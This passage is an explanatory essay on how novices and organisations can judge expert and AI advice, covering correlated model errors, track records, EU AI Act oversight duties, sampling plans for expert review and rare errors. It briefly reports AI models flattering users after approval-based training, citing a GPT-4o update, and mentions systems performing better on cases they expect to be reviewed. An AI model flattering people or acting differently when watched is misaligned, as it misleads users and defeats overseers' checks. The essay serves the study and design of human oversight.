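**Arguments.** Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also gives a little weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, but warns that a well-coached witness can do the same. In a language model, speed and smoothness are no evidence of knowledge, because the model is fluent whether it is right or wrong.

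Goldman's novice infers that the better debater has more expertise and is therefore more likely to be right. This inference doesn't work when two copies of one model debate, because they have the same expertise. The judge has to rely instead on true claims being easier to defend, which seemed to help somewhat in the COVID-19 debates.

**Agreement.** A second opinion is useful only if the second adviser might have disagreed when the first was wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

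chance that the adviser endorses the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the adviser endorses it if it is false

For a second adviser, both chances must be calculated given the first adviser's endorsement. A guru's follower repeats whatever the guru believes, true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many followers agree.

Many people check an AI answer by asking another model. Suppose two models, each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, give the same answer.

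| Relationship between the models' mistakes | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 80% |
| Correlated at 0.6 | 84% |
| Independent | 94% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Shi and colleagues found between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes. On those figures, a second model from a different company provides less than a third as much reassurance as an independent adviser would. Asking the same model again may provide almost none.

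Models pass medical and legal exams, but these exams test them working alone with all the facts supplied. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used the models did far worse than the models alone, so a patient who relied on a model's own score would badly overestimate how much a conversation with it was likely to help. Goldman also argues that people trained by a proven expert probably have similar expertise, but a new version of a good model may not deserve the same trust, as shown by the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

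**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model isn't paid for its answers, but its developer wants people to keep using it, and training on people's approval can teach it to agree with them. A novice can reduce this bias by not revealing which answer they hope for. Comparing several models won't reveal a bias they all share, just as Goldman's novice can't detect a bias common to a whole profession by consulting more of its members.

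Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the best evidence available to novices, because claims that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets predictions like this right must know something that others don't.

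Judging an adviser by its track record works better with AI than with people in one respect. A juror can't ask an expert witness to redo a hundred old cases, but a manager can easily have a model forecast months that have already passed. But the old cases mustn't be in the model's training data, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The record also has to be long enough. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the worse one will do at least as well on a test of 20 questions about a quarter of the time. With 100 questions, that falls to about 3%. And the answers to some questions never become obvious, such as whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment.

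*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It argues that novices can't settle the dispute themselves, and that assessing the rivals probably won't reliably give them a better-justified view either. That seems right when the novice has no track record to check and only two fluent arguments to go on. The best response may then be to put off the decision, or to choose the option that would do the least damage if it turned out to be wrong.

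### What European law requires of overseers

For some uses of AI, an organisation can't leave it to chance who does the overseeing. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
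- stay aware that they may trust the system too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them in it. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

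None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

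The marketing manager's forecast would probably not count as high-risk. The manager's employer does have a duty to help staff learn about AI. This duty has applied since February 2025, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Employers originally had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but the law explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

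Critics doubt that the oversight duties will work even once they apply. The two articles don't define how much competence is "necessary" or what share of errors an overseer should catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and puts too much responsibility on providers, when the system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. The experiments support their doubts, since repeated warnings that an AI could be wrong didn't stop people from following its wrong verdicts.

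Ben Green raises a more basic objection. After analysing 41 policy documents on human oversight, Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. Green wants institutions to show, before deploying a system, that their overseers can improve its decisions. Organisations often adopt an AI system because it makes fewer mistakes than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

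*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews this criticism but also cites cases in which operators did find automated systems' errors. It proposes that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. For example, an overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks the power to change the outcome, and one whose job is too dull for anyone to stay alert lacks control over their own actions.

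The law's defenders can point out that human oversight is meant to work alongside other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the Act's other requirements for these systems, which include accuracy, record keeping and risk management. Article 14, the oversight requirement, is meant for the risks that remain. This narrows the overseer's job but doesn't make it easier, because the remaining errors may be the ones the other measures couldn't detect.

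Sterz and colleagues require overseers to know that something may be wrong and what they can do about it, which takes less than full expertise. A nurse who can't read a scan may still notice that its "healthy" label doesn't fit the patient's symptoms, and can call a radiologist. Oversight by non-experts therefore depends a lot on whether they can reach an expert.

### How many results should an expert review?

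Experts are too expensive to review everything, so an organisation needs a rule for what reaches them. It could work like this:

1. Before using the system, list the results that could kill or ruin someone or that nobody could undo. An expert reviews every one of these.
2. A layperson judges the other results, preferably before seeing the AI's answer, and sends the expert any case where they disagree with it or don't know.
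3. The expert also reviews a random sample of the results that nobody sent.
4. If the sample contains a fault, the organisation stops relying on the system for that kind of case until the expert has found out how far the problem extends.

The random sample is there to find faults that laypeople don't notice. If a share *q* of the results is faulty and the expert reviews *n* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one fault is

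1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of results that are faulty | 50 reviewed | 150 reviewed | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.5% | About 30,000 |

When 2% of results are faulty, a sample of 50 will probably include a fault, and a sample of 150 almost certainly will. But the expert also has to recognise it. People inspecting spreadsheets caught 60% of faults on average. At that rate, an expert would have a 45% chance of finding a fault in the sample of 50 and an 84% chance in the sample of 150. Even if an expert who never misses a fault finds none in 50 results, the true share of faulty results could still be almost 6%. After 150 clean results, it could be about 2%.

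Finding a fault in a sample does little to fix the results outside it. If 20 of 1,000 results are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, and the other 19 will go out unless finding it leads to a wider search. Random review mostly measures how good the system is, which is why the fourth step matters. Even a specialist who can only rule answers out can help measure this.

Experts' time is usually better spent on cases that laypeople flag than on a random sample of the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are faulty, and lay reviewers flag 100 results, including 10 of the faulty ones. One in ten flagged results is then faulty, compared with one in 90 of the rest. A random sample of 50 from the rest has only a 44% chance of including a fault. But lay reviewers missed any fault found there, so the organisation can use it to decide what to teach them or what they should always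 pass on.

A system can also flag its own doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of one or more possible answers. Developers use past cases with known answers to make the set large enough to include the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and on some tasks this has produced better decisions than letting the person choose freely. However, the 95% is an average over all cases, so a system could meet it and still leave out the right answer in nearly every case of some uncommon kind.

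Gaube and colleagues similarly recommend dividing oversight among a front-line operator who watches individual results, a domain expert who reviews borderline ones, and developers who look for patterns over days or weeks. An expert who keeps finding the same fault in random samples needs a way to tell the developers, because correcting each case by hand doesn't fix the cause.

### Rare and grave errors

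Random review fails when an error is rare but serious. If a hospital system produced 1,000 results a month and one in 10,000 contained a fatal mistake, it would make such a mistake about every ten months. An expert who reviewed 50 random results a month would come across one about every 17 years, and in that time the system would have made about 20.

Reviewing more results is too slow to solve the problem, so it is better to test many examples of the rare case deliberately. If the danger is that the system misreads doses for very small babies, testers can give it 500 invented prescriptions for such babies. Someone has to think of the case first, but a nurse with no knowledge of AI could do that. For dangers that nobody has thought of, a fixed limit can help, such as a maximum dose that a pump will never exceed, whatever the system recommends.

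Errors may also be common but confined to one time or place. Even a large sample of the marketing manager's forecasts from March to June would contain no Christmas weeks. The organisation should sample separately from each season, region or type of customer, and take more from those where a mistake would do more harm. It should also choose the sample after the system has finished, so that neither the system nor the people running it can produce better work for the cases an expert will see.

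### When the expert is wrong

All these calculations treat the expert's verdict as correct. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty may be no more likely to be true than novices' judgements. This goes too far as a general rule, since radiologists read scans better than most people, but the warning is fair for fields where experts seldom find out whether they were right.

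AI safety research is probably one of those fields. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experts had judged better. They estimated that a human would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the person and the labels were equally reliable and their mistakes were independent, each would be right about 87% of the time. The best model matched the labels on only 60% of the 92 pairs. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. An organisation that needs to judge such proposals can't yet rely on an AI system to do it, but one expert's opinion isn't conclusive either.

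When faults are rare, most of those an expert reports in a random review can be false alarms. Suppose an expert recognises 60% of faulty results and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. In a sample of 50 results, one of them faulty, the expert will report about three faults on average, and only one in five of the reported faults will be real. If a second expert has to confirm each one without knowing the first expert's reasons, about three-quarters of the confirmed faults will be real, but the pair will confirm only 36% of the real faults. It therefore makes sense to confirm a fault before an expensive redesign, but the organisation should act on the first report of a fault that could kill someone.

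Two experts may also disagree without either being wrong. It helps to ask each what they expect to happen under each option. If two radiologists predict different numbers of missed tumours, they disagree about medicine, and more data or a third radiologist may settle it. If both expect a lower cut-off to cause 200 false alarms for each extra tumour found but disagree about whether to lower it, they disagree about whether finding one more tumour justifies 200 false alarms, and the patients should decide that.
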